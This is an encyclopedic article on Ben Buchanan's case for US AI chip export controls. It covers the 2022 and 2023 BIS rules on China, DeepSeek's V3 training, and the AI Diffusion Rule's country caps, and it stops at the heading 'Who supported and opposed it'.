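# Ben Buchanan's defense of US chip export controls and the AI Diffusion Rule

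## Ben Buchanan and his argument about computing power

Ben Buchanan is a scholar of cybersecurity and artificial intelligence who worked in President Joe Biden's White House from 2021 to January 2025, for the last year and a half as special adviser for AI. He helped design the US restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, and he has defended them in interviews and essays since leaving office. He argues that progress in AI depends above all on computing power, that the United States and its allies control the supply of the chips needed for it, and that they should therefore be careful about who can buy them. Officials, chipmakers and AI companies have fought over that idea three times, first over the controls on China that began in October 2022, then over the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which set limits worldwide, and then over President Trump's decisions in 2025 to let the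 chip designer Nvidia sell its H20 and H200 chips to China.

### Career

Buchanan researched hacking before he turned to chips. He studied at Georgetown University, earned a doctorate at King's College London, and wrote *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) and *The Hacker and the State* (2020), according to short biographies from the Knight First Amendment Institute and MIT Technology Review, both titled *Ben Buchanan*. He also directed the CyberAI Project at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank.

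CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, moved to the White House in 2021 and brought Buchanan in under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed it monthly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Buchanan served as director for technology and national security on the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy and defense staff. In June 2023 he became special adviser for AI, the post he held when he spoke to the Washington AI Network (2024). After the administration ended, he joined the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS) as an assistant professor.

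In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan said that he, Tarun Chhabra, Chris McGuire, Saif Khan and Teddy Collins were the small group that pushed for the chip policy from 2021. He described his own view as "always maximalist" and said that the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had to balance concerns that Buchanan did not.

### Chips, computing power and licenses

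An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. Training builds a model from data. The program makes a prediction, measures its error, adjusts billions of internal numbers (the model weights) and repeats the process. Inference is running the finished model to get answers. Both use computing power, which the industry calls "compute."

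Training and inference place different demands on a chip. Training speed depends mostly on how many calculations the chip can do each second. During inference, a language model has to reread its weights from memory for each new piece of text it generates, so high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory packaged with the chip, often limits its speed. A chip with mediocre processing power and plenty of HBM can be weak at training and very good at inference. Nvidia built the H20 that way to stay under US limits on processing power, as Buchanan explained in *America Will Come to Regret Selling A.I. Chips to China* (2025).

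Those limits come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. A company that wants to sell a controlled item to a given buyer or country must first get an export license from BIS, which can refuse. To decide which chips count as advanced, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak trillions of operations per second × bit length of those operations

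A chip that can do 500 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 500 × 16 = 8,000. If the same chip can do 1,000 trillion a second on 8-bit numbers, its TPP is still 1,000 × 8 = 8,000, so doubling the speed by using shorter numbers does not raise the score. The formula does not include memory.

### Why he thinks the lead matters

In *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, a March 2025 interview on The Ezra Klein Show, the journalist Ezra Klein asked Buchanan why the United States had to reach very powerful AI before China. Buchanan answered by citing President Kennedy's 1962 speech at Rice University about going to the moon. Kennedy said that space science has no conscience of its own, and that the United States could help decide whether space would be peaceful or a place of war only if it held "a position of preeminence". Buchanan thinks the same holds for AI.

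His examples were cyber operations and intelligence analysis. Breaking into an adversary's network requires finding and exploiting a flaw in its software, and a better AI system should find more flaws, faster. A break-in can yield more data than analysts can read, and AI can sort that too. American agencies already collect more satellite images than their staff can look at. Buchanan said he would not want to live in a world where China had these abilities and the United States did not.

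This was largely a forecast when he said it. By the time of the ChinaTalk interview, he could cite two examples. Google's AI system Big Sleep had found serious unknown flaws in software, and the AI company Anthropic had reported an intrusion campaign, which it attributed to China, in which AI carried out key steps on its own. He also warned against hype. He thought the same tools might eventually favor defenders, who could scan their code before releasing it. He expected the danger to come during the transition, when old systems such as those running power grids would still lack the new protections.

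In office, Buchanan gave a narrower reason for the chip controls. He told The Cipher Brief in about March 2024 that they were meant to stop China from using the technology to modernize its military and oppress its people. On ChinaTalk he added that the official justification had cited nuclear weapons and code-breaking, and that the policy made sense without any belief in artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost any mental task a person can. The narrow and broad arguments need different evidence. The narrow one needs proof that the Chinese military or police benefit from American chips, while the broad one, about preeminence, needs a firm link between having more chips and having better AI.

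### Computing power over data

Buchanan set out that link in *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, a summer 2020 article for Foreign Affairs that the magazine Majalla has republished in full. He thought commentators were wrong to focus on data as the key input. They often compared data to oil, which made China look like the Saudi Arabia of AI because of its huge population and intrusive bureaucracy.

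He worked from a framework he called the AI triad, which he summarized in CSET's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Data are the examples, algorithms are the procedures for learning from them, and computing power carries out those procedures. The triad itself does not rank the three, but the Foreign Affairs article did, based on two sets of numbers.

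One was the growth in computing power behind the top AI projects. The AI company OpenAI had calculated that it rose by a factor of 300,000 between 2012 and 2018. Moore's law, under which chips double in power about every two years, accounts for a factor of only eight over six years. Buchanan credited the rest to chips designed for machine learning and to "parallelization", which means training one system on many chips at once. If he is right about the causes, the number of chips a developer can get matters at least as much as their quality.

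The other was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Training it took the equivalent of 3,640 quadrillion calculations per second for a full day, or about 3 × 10²³ calculations. The example chip above, at its full speed of 500 trillion calculations per second, would need roughly 20 years to do that many. Buchanan wrote that GPT-3's data and its 175 billion parameters got most of the attention, but that both would have been useless without the hardware.

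He found further support in the scaling laws, which are measured relationships between the resources put into a model and its performance. A team that included Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, published the best-known version in 2020. They found that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as computing power, data and model size grow together. The curve is a power law, so each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by about the same percentage. A company can therefore plan and pay for progress, though each further step takes ten times as much computing power as the last. On ChinaTalk, Buchanan said the paper was probably the strongest technical signal of that period and that the laws had held in the five years since.

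The argument is weakest on algorithms, because a country short of chips can partly catch up if engineers learn to get the same result from fewer calculations. Klein pressed Buchanan on this after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a strong model that it had apparently trained cheaply. Buchanan replied that American companies look for the same savings and use them to build more capable models, so the most advanced models stay expensive while older abilities become cheap.

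The evidence from 2025 only partly settles the matter. In *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (May 2025), the think tank RAND predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones within the year, even though the United States had far more and better chips. Later that year, Buchanan and Collins maintained in *The AI Grand Bargain* (2025) that no Chinese firm could yet match the best American ones. On either account, the American lead in models was much smaller than the lead in hardware. RAND saw the value of the hardware lead in how widely a country can use AI across its economy, which is a different reason to care about chips from the one Buchanan gave in 2020.

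### Who controls the supply, and who should get the chips

Advanced chips are hard to make, and few places can do it. Buchanan wrote in a 2020 article that a new factory cost more than $20 billion, with single machines costing more than $100 million. American companies dominated chip-design software, and the leading factories were in the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. Japan, the Netherlands and the United States together held over 90 percent of the chip-making equipment market.

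China had been trying to break into the chip industry since 1977, when its planners expected to compete internationally within several years. In 2014 it set up a national fund to help meet 80 percent of its own demand for chips by 2030. In 2020 it still imported 84 percent of its chips, and foreign companies produced half of those made in China. In July 2025 Buchanan put China's output of AI chips at about 200,000 a year, compared with more than 10 million sold by American chipmakers.

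The United States shares this control with the Netherlands and Japan. It cannot cut off the supply of either country's machines unless that country cooperates, willingly or under pressure. Buchanan cited a precedent from 2018, when the first Trump administration persuaded the Netherlands to block the sale of a $150 million machine to China.

He therefore recommended that the United States consider restricting exports of certain chips, or of the equipment to make them, and invest more at home. He was more cautious about restrictions in 2020 than he later became. He wrote that controls might bring diminishing returns, and that taking away Western competition "could simply help China build its industry in the long run". Because of that risk, he thought limits on equipment were the most promising option, since China was less likely to manage without it. His opponents have raised the same objection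 against him ever since, arguing that controls could help China build its own industry.

Klein raised another objection, that cutting a rival off from the central technology of the coming era is antagonistic and might make it compete harder. Buchanan knew this concern from his early academic work on the security dilemma, in which states misread each other's defensive moves as threats. He conceded that China probably did see the controls that way "to some degree", but said he did not regret them "for a second". He argued that declining to sell someone your best technology is not a declaration of war, and said the administration had also sent him to Geneva to talk to Chinese officials about AI safety.

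### What a lead is worth

Buchanan said on ChinaTalk that the best defense of building a lead in computing power is that "it buys us time". He said a country gets "zero points" if it wastes that time.

He divides the AI contest with China into three competitions:

1. Building the best models, the frontier. This is where computing power helps most, and private companies do the work.
2. Spreading AI through the world and winning the global market, developing countries included.
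3. Getting the technology into use in the military and the intelligence agencies.

Chip controls mainly serve the first. They can hurt in the second, since a country that limits its chip sales may lose customers to a rival that does not, and this became a central issue in the fight over the AI Diffusion Rule. For the third, Buchanan cites the tank as a warning. Britain and France invented it in the First World War, and Germany worked out how to use it in time for the Second. He fears that American companies will invent AI and other countries' armed forces will master it. His own experience was not encouraging. For nearly all his time in the White House, he said, staff could not use the new AI tools on government computers, even unclassified ones.

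The United States could also waste its lead by failing to supply enough electricity to run its chips. Buchanan and Collins noted that China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States.

Buchanan has given different accounts of how to use the lead. He told Klein he would ideally use it for safety and coordination, possibly with China, and for "not rushing ahead". Speaking to ChinaTalk some nine months later, he stressed rapid adoption by the national security agencies. A government could try to do both, but the two aims are in tension, and anyone judging whether the time was used well would first need to know which he meant.

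### His interests

When Klein introduced Buchanan on March 4, 2025, he told listeners that Buchanan did not work for an AI lab and was not being paid by one. In a New York Times essay on July 24, Buchanan disclosed that he did advisory work for AI companies, "including Anthropic". He repeated the disclosure in Foreign Affairs and on ChinaTalk, and the author's note to *Trump Is Doubling Down on His Disastrous A.I. Chip Policy* (2025), by Buchanan and Pottinger, describes him as an adviser to AI and cybersecurity companies. None of these disclosures includes a start date, so the work either began or became public between March and July 2025.

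The connection matters because Anthropic supports the export controls and wrote to the Trump administration in early 2025 urging it to keep them. Klein pointed out that AI developers tend to favor the controls, while chipmakers, especially Nvidia, tend to oppose them.

Critics trace the link further back, to CSET's funding. The Washington Examiner reported that CSET got almost all its money in those years from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021. Senator Ted Cruz had complained in 2024 that staff recruited this way might be shaping policy for their organizations' funders. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and answered only to Biden and the senior White House staff.

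Buchanan argued for export controls in the summer of 2020, before Anthropic had raised any money and about five years before he disclosed working for it, so his fees from the company cannot explain where his view came from. They are still a good reason to check his figures against other people's, and Nvidia's figures need the same check.

### Main interviews and essays

- Summer 2020: "The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong", Foreign Affairs.
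- About March 2024: interview with The Cipher Brief, while in office.
- June 19, 2024: interview with the Washington AI Network, while in office.
- March 4, 2025: The Ezra Klein Show.
- July 24, 2025: "America Will Come to Regret Selling A.I. Chips to China", New York Times, on the H20.
- November/December 2025: "The AI Grand Bargain", Foreign Affairs, with Tantum Collins, a former National Security Council colleague.
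- December 2025: "Trump Is Doubling Down on His Disastrous A.I. Chip Policy", New York Times, on the H200, with Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration.
- January 2026: ChinaTalk, recorded in late 2025.

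## The controls on selling AI chips to China

On October 7, 2022, BIS began requiring an export license to sell the most advanced AI chips to China and said it would normally refuse to grant one. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes them. BIS therefore relied partly on the foreign direct product rule, which gives it authority over goods made abroad with American technology. The same package restricted sales of the machines Chinese factories would need to make advanced chips.

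### What the rules measured

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it had a TPP of 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The data speed matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another, and slow links leave fast processors idle.

Nvidia's A100 and H100 reached the limits on both processing power and link speed. Within months the company was offering Chinese customers two substitutes, the A800 and the H800, which kept the processing power but didn't need a license because their link speed was cut to 400 gigabytes per second.

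| Chip | Processing power | Link speed (GB per second) | License for China under the 2022 rule | License for China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 5,000 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | about 5,000 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |

The H800 had more than three times the processing power BIS had set as its limit, and Chinese companies could buy it legally from the spring of 2023 until October.

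BIS then dropped the link-speed test. From October 2023, any AI chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a license. To stop buyers from wiring together many smaller chips instead, BIS added a test for less powerful ones:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimeters

A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 needed a license if its density, or TPP per square millimeter, was 5.92 or more. For example, a chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimeters had a density of 6.7 and needed a license. With the same TPP and an area of 800 square millimeters, its density would be 2.5, and it could be sold to China without a license. A large, slow chip such as Nvidia's H20 could therefore still comply.

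On December 2, 2024, BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The new limit was 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimeter of memory, low enough to cover every type of HBM then in production. This hurt Chinese companies that designed their own AI chips and imported the memory for them. It did not affect memory already packaged with a chip that was legal to sell, so the H20 could still go to China with its HBM.

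### The case Buchanan made in office

A week after the HBM rule, Buchanan defended the controls at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, in an interview with Gregory Allen, who runs its AI center (*Fireside Chat*, 2024). Buchanan said the HBM rule was "not a regulation I worked on", but guessed that it was written because this memory had become vital to AI chips and the earlier rules had missed it.

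The 2022 rule was Buchanan's own project. According to Allen, the government justified it with procurement records showing that China had put American chips into military systems and used them to develop nuclear weapons and their delivery systems. Buchanan called these facts "indisputable" and added, "that's kind of all you need".

They are enough to justify refusing chips to the Chinese military. But BIS also cut off China's internet companies, and justifying that requires a further premise, either that the United States cannot tell which civilian buyers will pass chips on to the military, or that advanced AI in China is dangerous whoever builds it. Buchanan had believed the second since before he entered government. When Allen asked whether the administration had this in mind in 2022, Buchanan pointed to his own 2020 article and would not speak for his colleagues. Allen noted that officials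 must give a legal reason for a rule but need not list every reason they had.

Buchanan later claimed on ChinaTalk that the policy makes sense without assuming AGI. That is true of the weapons argument, because simulating a warhead or breaking a code takes a lot of computing power but doesn't require AI. The wider ban still depends on a belief that AI will matter a great deal to national security, even if it falls well short of AGI.

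Allen thought this gap had made the policy harder to explain to allies. A presidential memorandum of October 2024 explained why computing power was central to the competition with China, and Allen wished BIS had done so two years earlier. Buchanan replied that allies were probably paying more attention to a September 2022 speech in which Jake Sullivan named computing power as an area where the United States should keep the largest lead it could.

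He also asked people to judge the policy by what allies did afterward. The Netherlands and Japan both limited their own exports of chipmaking machines after the United States acted. Buchanan took no personal credit for this. Allen asked whether the United States needed something stricter, like COCOM, the Cold War body in which any member could veto a sale to the Soviet Union. Buchanan doubted it. He preferred to act first and then persuade allies, and he thought the record showed that this worked.

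### Whether the controls feed a race

On The Ezra Klein Show in March 2025, Klein worried that AI was maturing just as the United States and China were competing for dominance. He feared that each country would hurry to hand decisions to systems it did not understand, because it worried that the other would do so first. Buchanan said he shared much of this discomfort. Export controls appealed to him partly for this reason, since he thought they could slow China at one particular point without making the arms race worse.

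Klein doubted that Beijing would see it that way. When Buchanan brought up the security dilemma, Klein answered that China had read American aims correctly, since US officials did want to reach powerful AI first and Buchanan had just said so. This was a serious objection, because talks can clear up a misunderstanding but not a real conflict of aims. Buchanan partly conceded the point but argued that two countries can compete over a technology and still discuss its dangers. He cited the Geneva meeting and a line in President Biden's executive order on AI about working even with competitors. At CSIS he had also cited a United Nations resolution on AI with 123 co-sponsors, including China.

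Events in late 2024 gave each of them some support. That November, Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, so two years of chip controls had not ended cooperation on AI. Yet the day after BIS announced the HBM rule, China plainly retaliated by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons. It is less clear whether the controls made China try harder at AI itself, because it had been spending heavily to replace foreign chips since 2014.

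Klein also raised Nvidia's argument that losing China shrinks its market. Buchanan first replied that every advanced chip would find a buyer anyway and that Nvidia's shares had risen tenfold since October 2022. When Klein told him to answer the strong version of the argument, Buchanan agreed that a bigger market would let Nvidia charge somewhat more, but said national security was worth the cost. His second answer is better, because the rise in Nvidia's shares shows only that it could afford the controls, not how much they cost.

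### DeepSeek

Buchanan told Klein that the White House had been watching DeepSeek since about November 2023. He thought the public had panicked over the wrong model. American technology shares fell in January 2025 after DeepSeek released R1, which works through problems in steps. But the company's gains in efficiency had already appeared a month earlier in V3, the model that R1 extended.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek built its V3 model. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text, a design called a mixture of experts. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2022 limits. The main training stage took less than two months. The whole run used 2.788 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip running for an hour), which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price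 of $2 an hour.

The report stated that this sum left out all earlier research and experiments, but many people took it to be the cost of creating DeepSeek's model. The sum is also based on a hypothetical rental price, and buying 2,048 chips would cost far more.

The training run still used little compute for a model of V3's quality. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B performed no better than V3, though it took 30.84 million hours on the better H100, about eleven times as many. The paper concludes that export controls cannot completely stop a country from building models close to the best.

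Buchanan drew nearly the opposite lesson, telling Klein that DeepSeek was still short of computing power and that the United States should "tighten the screws". He cited the company's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who had said in 2024 that money was not the difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Liang was in a good position to know, and had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective. But he said it before V3 came out, and DeepSeek went on to build a model close to the frontier despite the shortage.

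Buchanan also said that V3 had not broken the scaling laws, the usual relationship between computing power and results. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) supports him. It used standard formulas to estimate that training a model of V3's design should take 2.9 × 10²⁴ calculations and about 2.5 million GPU hours, close to the 2.8 million hours DeepSeek reported. V3 was cheap to train because of how its engineers designed it.

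DeepSeek used a chip for V3 that was legal in 2023 because of the flaw in the 2022 rule. V3 is therefore evidence that the 2022 rule failed, but it is little evidence about the stricter rule that replaced it. Buchanan added that DeepSeek also seemed to have smuggled some of its chips, which would be a failure of enforcement.

Critics also argue that scarcity forced Chinese engineers to become efficient. The V3 report lends this some support. It describes DualPipe, software that keeps chips calculating while data travels between them, and the 2022 rule was meant to limit communication between chips. The support is only partial, because Nvidia slowed the H800's links to other chips in the same server, while DualPipe mainly hides delays between servers. American developers face those delays too, so they had good reason to look for the same savings, and Buchanan said they were doing so. The controls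 may have sped up this work in China, but the V3 report is not enough to establish by how much.

### Algorithms and chips in late 2026

In late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the strongest American ones. Buchanan can point out that the American lead has lasted, and his critics can respond that four years of controls have not made it long. The gap alone does not show how much the controls contributed, because nobody can observe how China would have done with all the chips it wanted.

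Anthropic, which supports the controls and has paid Buchanan as an adviser, provided new evidence on how much computing power a leading model needs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), responded to OpenAI's proposal that laboratories slow down at agreed levels of capability. He disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records, with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each, and he credited rapid progress in algorithms. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan argued that the amount of computing power used in training is no longer a sufficient guide to what a model can do.

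That total is about 34 times what V3 needed. At the rate DeepSeek achieved, 50,000 H800s could finish the training run in roughly 80 days. Controls that leave a Chinese company with tens of thousands of good chips would not prevent a run of this size. The company might lack Anthropic's methods, but chip controls do not protect those. Buchanan himself had raised this problem with Klein, saying that AI researchers discuss their techniques at the right San Francisco house party.

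Kaplan's data also complicate the claim that scaling laws have held. Those laws predict a model's error in guessing text during its first stage of training. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on practice tasks. Radar Digital reported that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same error after the first stage but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. The laws can hold and still leave out a growing part of what makes a model useful. In hindsight, R1 deserved more attention than Buchanan gave it, because it showed a Chinese company getting large gains from reinforcement learning.

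On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that the 10²⁶ figure includes reinforcement learning, and called it bad news for any agreement that relies on monitoring computing power. But another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. Anthropic also believes that it trains more efficiently than its rivals, co-founder Sam McCandlish said, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, so other developers might need more calculations for the same result.

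Anthropic still seems to need more chips. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Besides the final training run, a developer needs computing power to serve its customers and run the experiments that produce better algorithms. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Chip controls can slow down both the experiments and the service to customers, even in a country that can afford the final training run. This is a weaker claim than Buchanan made in 2020, when he used the cost of training GPT-3 to show why chips mattered, but the evidence for it is better.

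### What Buchanan would have done differently

Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he would change little about the policy except to do more, sooner. He would have limited chips by performance density in 2022 instead of waiting a year. That limit would have covered the H800, whose density was more than three times the later threshold, and DeepSeek would have had to train V3 on a different chip. He would also have restricted HBM earlier.

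Buchanan's regret about chipmaking equipment matters more in the long run, because a country with the right machines can eventually make its own chips. The host, Jordan Schneider, pointed out that equipment exports to China had doubled after the controls began, and that BIS might list one Chinese factory but not another across the street. Buchanan said the more aggressive option would have been to use the foreign direct product rule to ban nearly all such exports, as the United States had done with chips, without first negotiating with the Dutch and the Japanese. This is in tension with his remarks at CSIS a year earlier, when he described those two countries' cooperation as a legacy to be proud of. Negotiating secured that cooperation but also gave China time to stockpile equipment.

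Enforcement was the other weakness. At CSIS, Allen raised press reports of large-scale smuggling and of TSMC making AI chips that ended up with the Chinese company Huawei. Buchanan would not discuss particular cases, saying the White House rightly stayed out of them. He quoted his BIS colleagues' saying, "you don't dam half a river", and agreed that poor enforcement would threaten the logic of the whole policy.

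On ChinaTalk, Buchanan said "the best counterargument I never heard" was that the American government is not able to enforce the controls. Officials might write good rules, but Chinese buyers would work through subsidiaries, and BIS has been short of money for years. He rejects this argument because he thinks the government could build the capacity it lacks, and he said the administration had hired probably more than a thousand people for AI work across many agencies in 2023 and 2024. Yet he also listed stronger enforcement among the things he wished he had pushed for while in office.

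## The AI Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal

The controls on China left a gap, because a Chinese company could still try to get AI chips through a subsidiary or supplier in another country. On January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office, BIS published a worldwide rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Exporters had until May 15 to comply, but on May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so most of the evidence for and against it consists of forecasts.

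BIS had two main aims. One was to stop diversion, the transfer of legally exported chips to buyers barred from having them. It cited reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips. The other was to keep the largest clusters of linked chips, which train the most advanced models, in the United States and in countries where it saw little risk of diversion or misuse. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes a balance of three priorities: control over the technology, promotion of American products, and leverage for deals with other governments.

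### How the limits worked

The rule required a license to export an advanced AI chip to any country, and then made exceptions that depended on where the buyer was based. It sorted countries into three groups:

- The United States and 18 partners. Twelve are in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy, Spain, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The others are Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a license if they certified that they would follow certain conditions.
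- China, Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo. The existing strict controls stayed as they were.
- Everyone else, including India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

The caps applied to this middle group. BIS stated them in TPP, its measure of a chip's power. One H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the basic cap for a country works out as:

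790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips

BIS would normally approve licenses until a country reached its cap, and then refuse them. Newer chips with a higher TPP would use up the cap faster. Buyers in the middle group also had other routes:

| Route | Limit in TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, no license needed | 26.9 million per buyer per year | about 1,700 |
| Ordinary licenses | 790 million per country for 2025–2027 | about 50,000 |
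| Ordinary licenses, if the government gave security assurances | up to 1.58 billion per country | about 100,000 |
| Approved national data center operator | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.064 billion in 2027, per company per country | about 40,000, rising to 320,000 |

A country could end up with far more than 50,000 chips because several national operators could work there, each with its own allowance, and their chips did not count toward the country's cap. The operators had to pass a review and meet security requirements.

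Companies based in the United States or a partner country could apply for a broader approval, which let them build data centers almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. They could place no more than 25 percent of their total computing power outside the United States and the partner countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

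An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of one million H100s could put up to 500,000 abroad. Up to 250,000 of those could go to middle-group countries, including up to 70,000 to a single country such as India, which is more than India's whole basic cap. The easiest way for a middle-group country to host a lot of computing power was to let an American company own it.

BIS set the allowances for national operators about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. This assumed that frontier models would keep needing larger clusters, which later evidence makes look doubtful. DeepSeek trained V3 on only about 2,000 chips, and a single buyer in the middle group could have bought 1,700 chips of similar power each year without a license. A country's basic cap of 50,000 chips would also have been enough for a training run of 10²⁶ calculations. By Kaplan's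 account, most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed less than that.

### The control on model weights

The rule also created a new control on the weights of closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken 10²⁶ operations or more. BIS would normally refuse to let those weights go to anyone outside the United States and the 18 partners. American and partner-country companies that met security standards could still store them in middle-group countries. BIS reasoned that because weights are easy to copy, it would be hard to stop them from spreading after a single theft.

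By design, the control did not cover open models (whose weights anyone can download), closed models less capable than the best open one, or access over the internet. A company in Brazil could therefore use the best American models online without holding the weights.

BIS called the amount of computation "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. By late 2026 it needed a better measure, because most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year would have fallen below the threshold, according to Kaplan's figures.

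### Buchanan's part in it

Buchanan previewed the thinking behind the rule at CSIS on December 9, 2024, about five weeks before BIS published it. Gregory Allen mentioned a report that the UAE had received licenses to buy Nvidia chips for data centers with Microsoft, and asked how the government should make such decisions. Buchanan said the priority was to keep chips from reaching China. He said the government would want to know where the chips were going and who was using them, and would "probably have some thoughts on the number of chips". He also accepted that American companies had good reasons to run some data centers abroad.

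The rule followed this outline closely. BIS would use the worldwide license requirement to see where chips went, the approval process to learn who ran them, and the caps to limit their number.

Allen also asked why new data centers should be in the United States when Canada or the UAE could host them. Buchanan replied that the United States had regretted sending industries such as chip manufacturing overseas. But he said he did not want to be "totally protectionist" and that companies had some freedom to choose their sites. The rule was stricter than his answer suggests, since it required American operators to keep half their computing power in the United States.

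It is unclear how much of the rule Buchanan wrote. He told Allen that "we are trying to build a policy" on exports to third countries, but by "we" he may have meant only the administration. BIS named the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the intelligence agencies as its partners. The rule fits his principles, but there is less evidence of his role in it than in the 2022 controls, which he has described helping to create.

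Buchanan defended the policy after leaving office, at a Johns Hopkins University symposium on April 7, 2025, which Combs (2025) covered for The National in *'Nvidia has done just fine'*. He applied his 2020 argument about computing power to the whole world, concluding that "we should be careful where we send this". The argument supports some limit on exports to third countries, but it doesn't justify setting that limit at 50,000 chips or including Spain but not Portugal in the top group.

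### Sales and paperwork

Nvidia was among the rule's fiercest critics. Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs, called it a "200-plus-page regulatory morass, drafted in secret", as Combs reported. BIS did skip the usual public comment period before issuing the rule, as export-control law allows, and asked for comments afterward. The agency estimated that the rule would add 800 filings, with a license application taking about half an hour and a license exception an hour and a half. Those estimates cover only the filing itself. Securing a data center and checking its customers would take much longer, so Nvidia's complaint about the burden was reasonable for buyers who wanted large numbers of chips.

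Buchanan answered the complaint about lost sales by saying that Nvidia's shares had done very well, at least before the new tariffs, and that the company had "done just fine" because demand for AI chips was extraordinary. He had told Klein much the same about lost sales to China. The share price is even weaker evidence here than it was for China, because companies did not yet have to comply with the diffusion rule. His point about demand is stronger. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a cap on sales to Malaysia changes who gets the chips without reducing how many it sells. That holds only while chips are scarce, and the caps were to run through 2027.

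### Friends in the second group

Many countries in the middle group were friends of the United States. The National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* pointed to Iceland, Israel and much of the European Union, and objected that the rule gave them no clear path into the top group. Only 10 of the EU's 27 members were in the top group.

BIS said it chose the 18 partners because their governments had taken steps against diversion and their companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served common interests. Those are sensible tests, but BIS did not explain how individual countries had failed them. A government that gave the right assurances could get its cap doubled, but its country would stay in the middle group. The way BIS sorted countries was the weakest part of the rule, and BIS could have fixed it by publishing what a country had to do to move up.

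The National Law Review also noted a proposal to drop the groups and negotiate with one country at a time. The United States could then reward a government for good enforcement, but buyers would be unsure of the terms until their government had struck a deal, whereas the diffusion rule gave them three years of figures to plan with.

### Would buyers have turned to China?

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in February 2025 that the rule would help China spread its AI technology, as China had done with 5G networks a decade earlier. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned more broadly that countries short of American chips might turn to a separate set of AI technologies, with more open-source development, that China would come to lead.

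Defenders of the rule answered that most of the world's AI data centers were already in the United States and the partner countries, so the caps would affect few places. CSIS replied that this understated the harm to countries that had built their plans around AI, such as Malaysia, which was on course to have the world's third-largest data center industry by 2026.

A better answer is that China had few chips to sell. Buchanan estimated a full year's production at about 200,000. Even if each chip had been as good as an H100, that would have filled the basic caps of only four countries and left none for China. Huawei therefore could not have replaced Nvidia in the short run. But Smith was describing a slower process. Governments choose suppliers for many years, and a country that expected American limits to continue would have had a reason to help a Chinese alternative grow.

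### Who supported and opposed it

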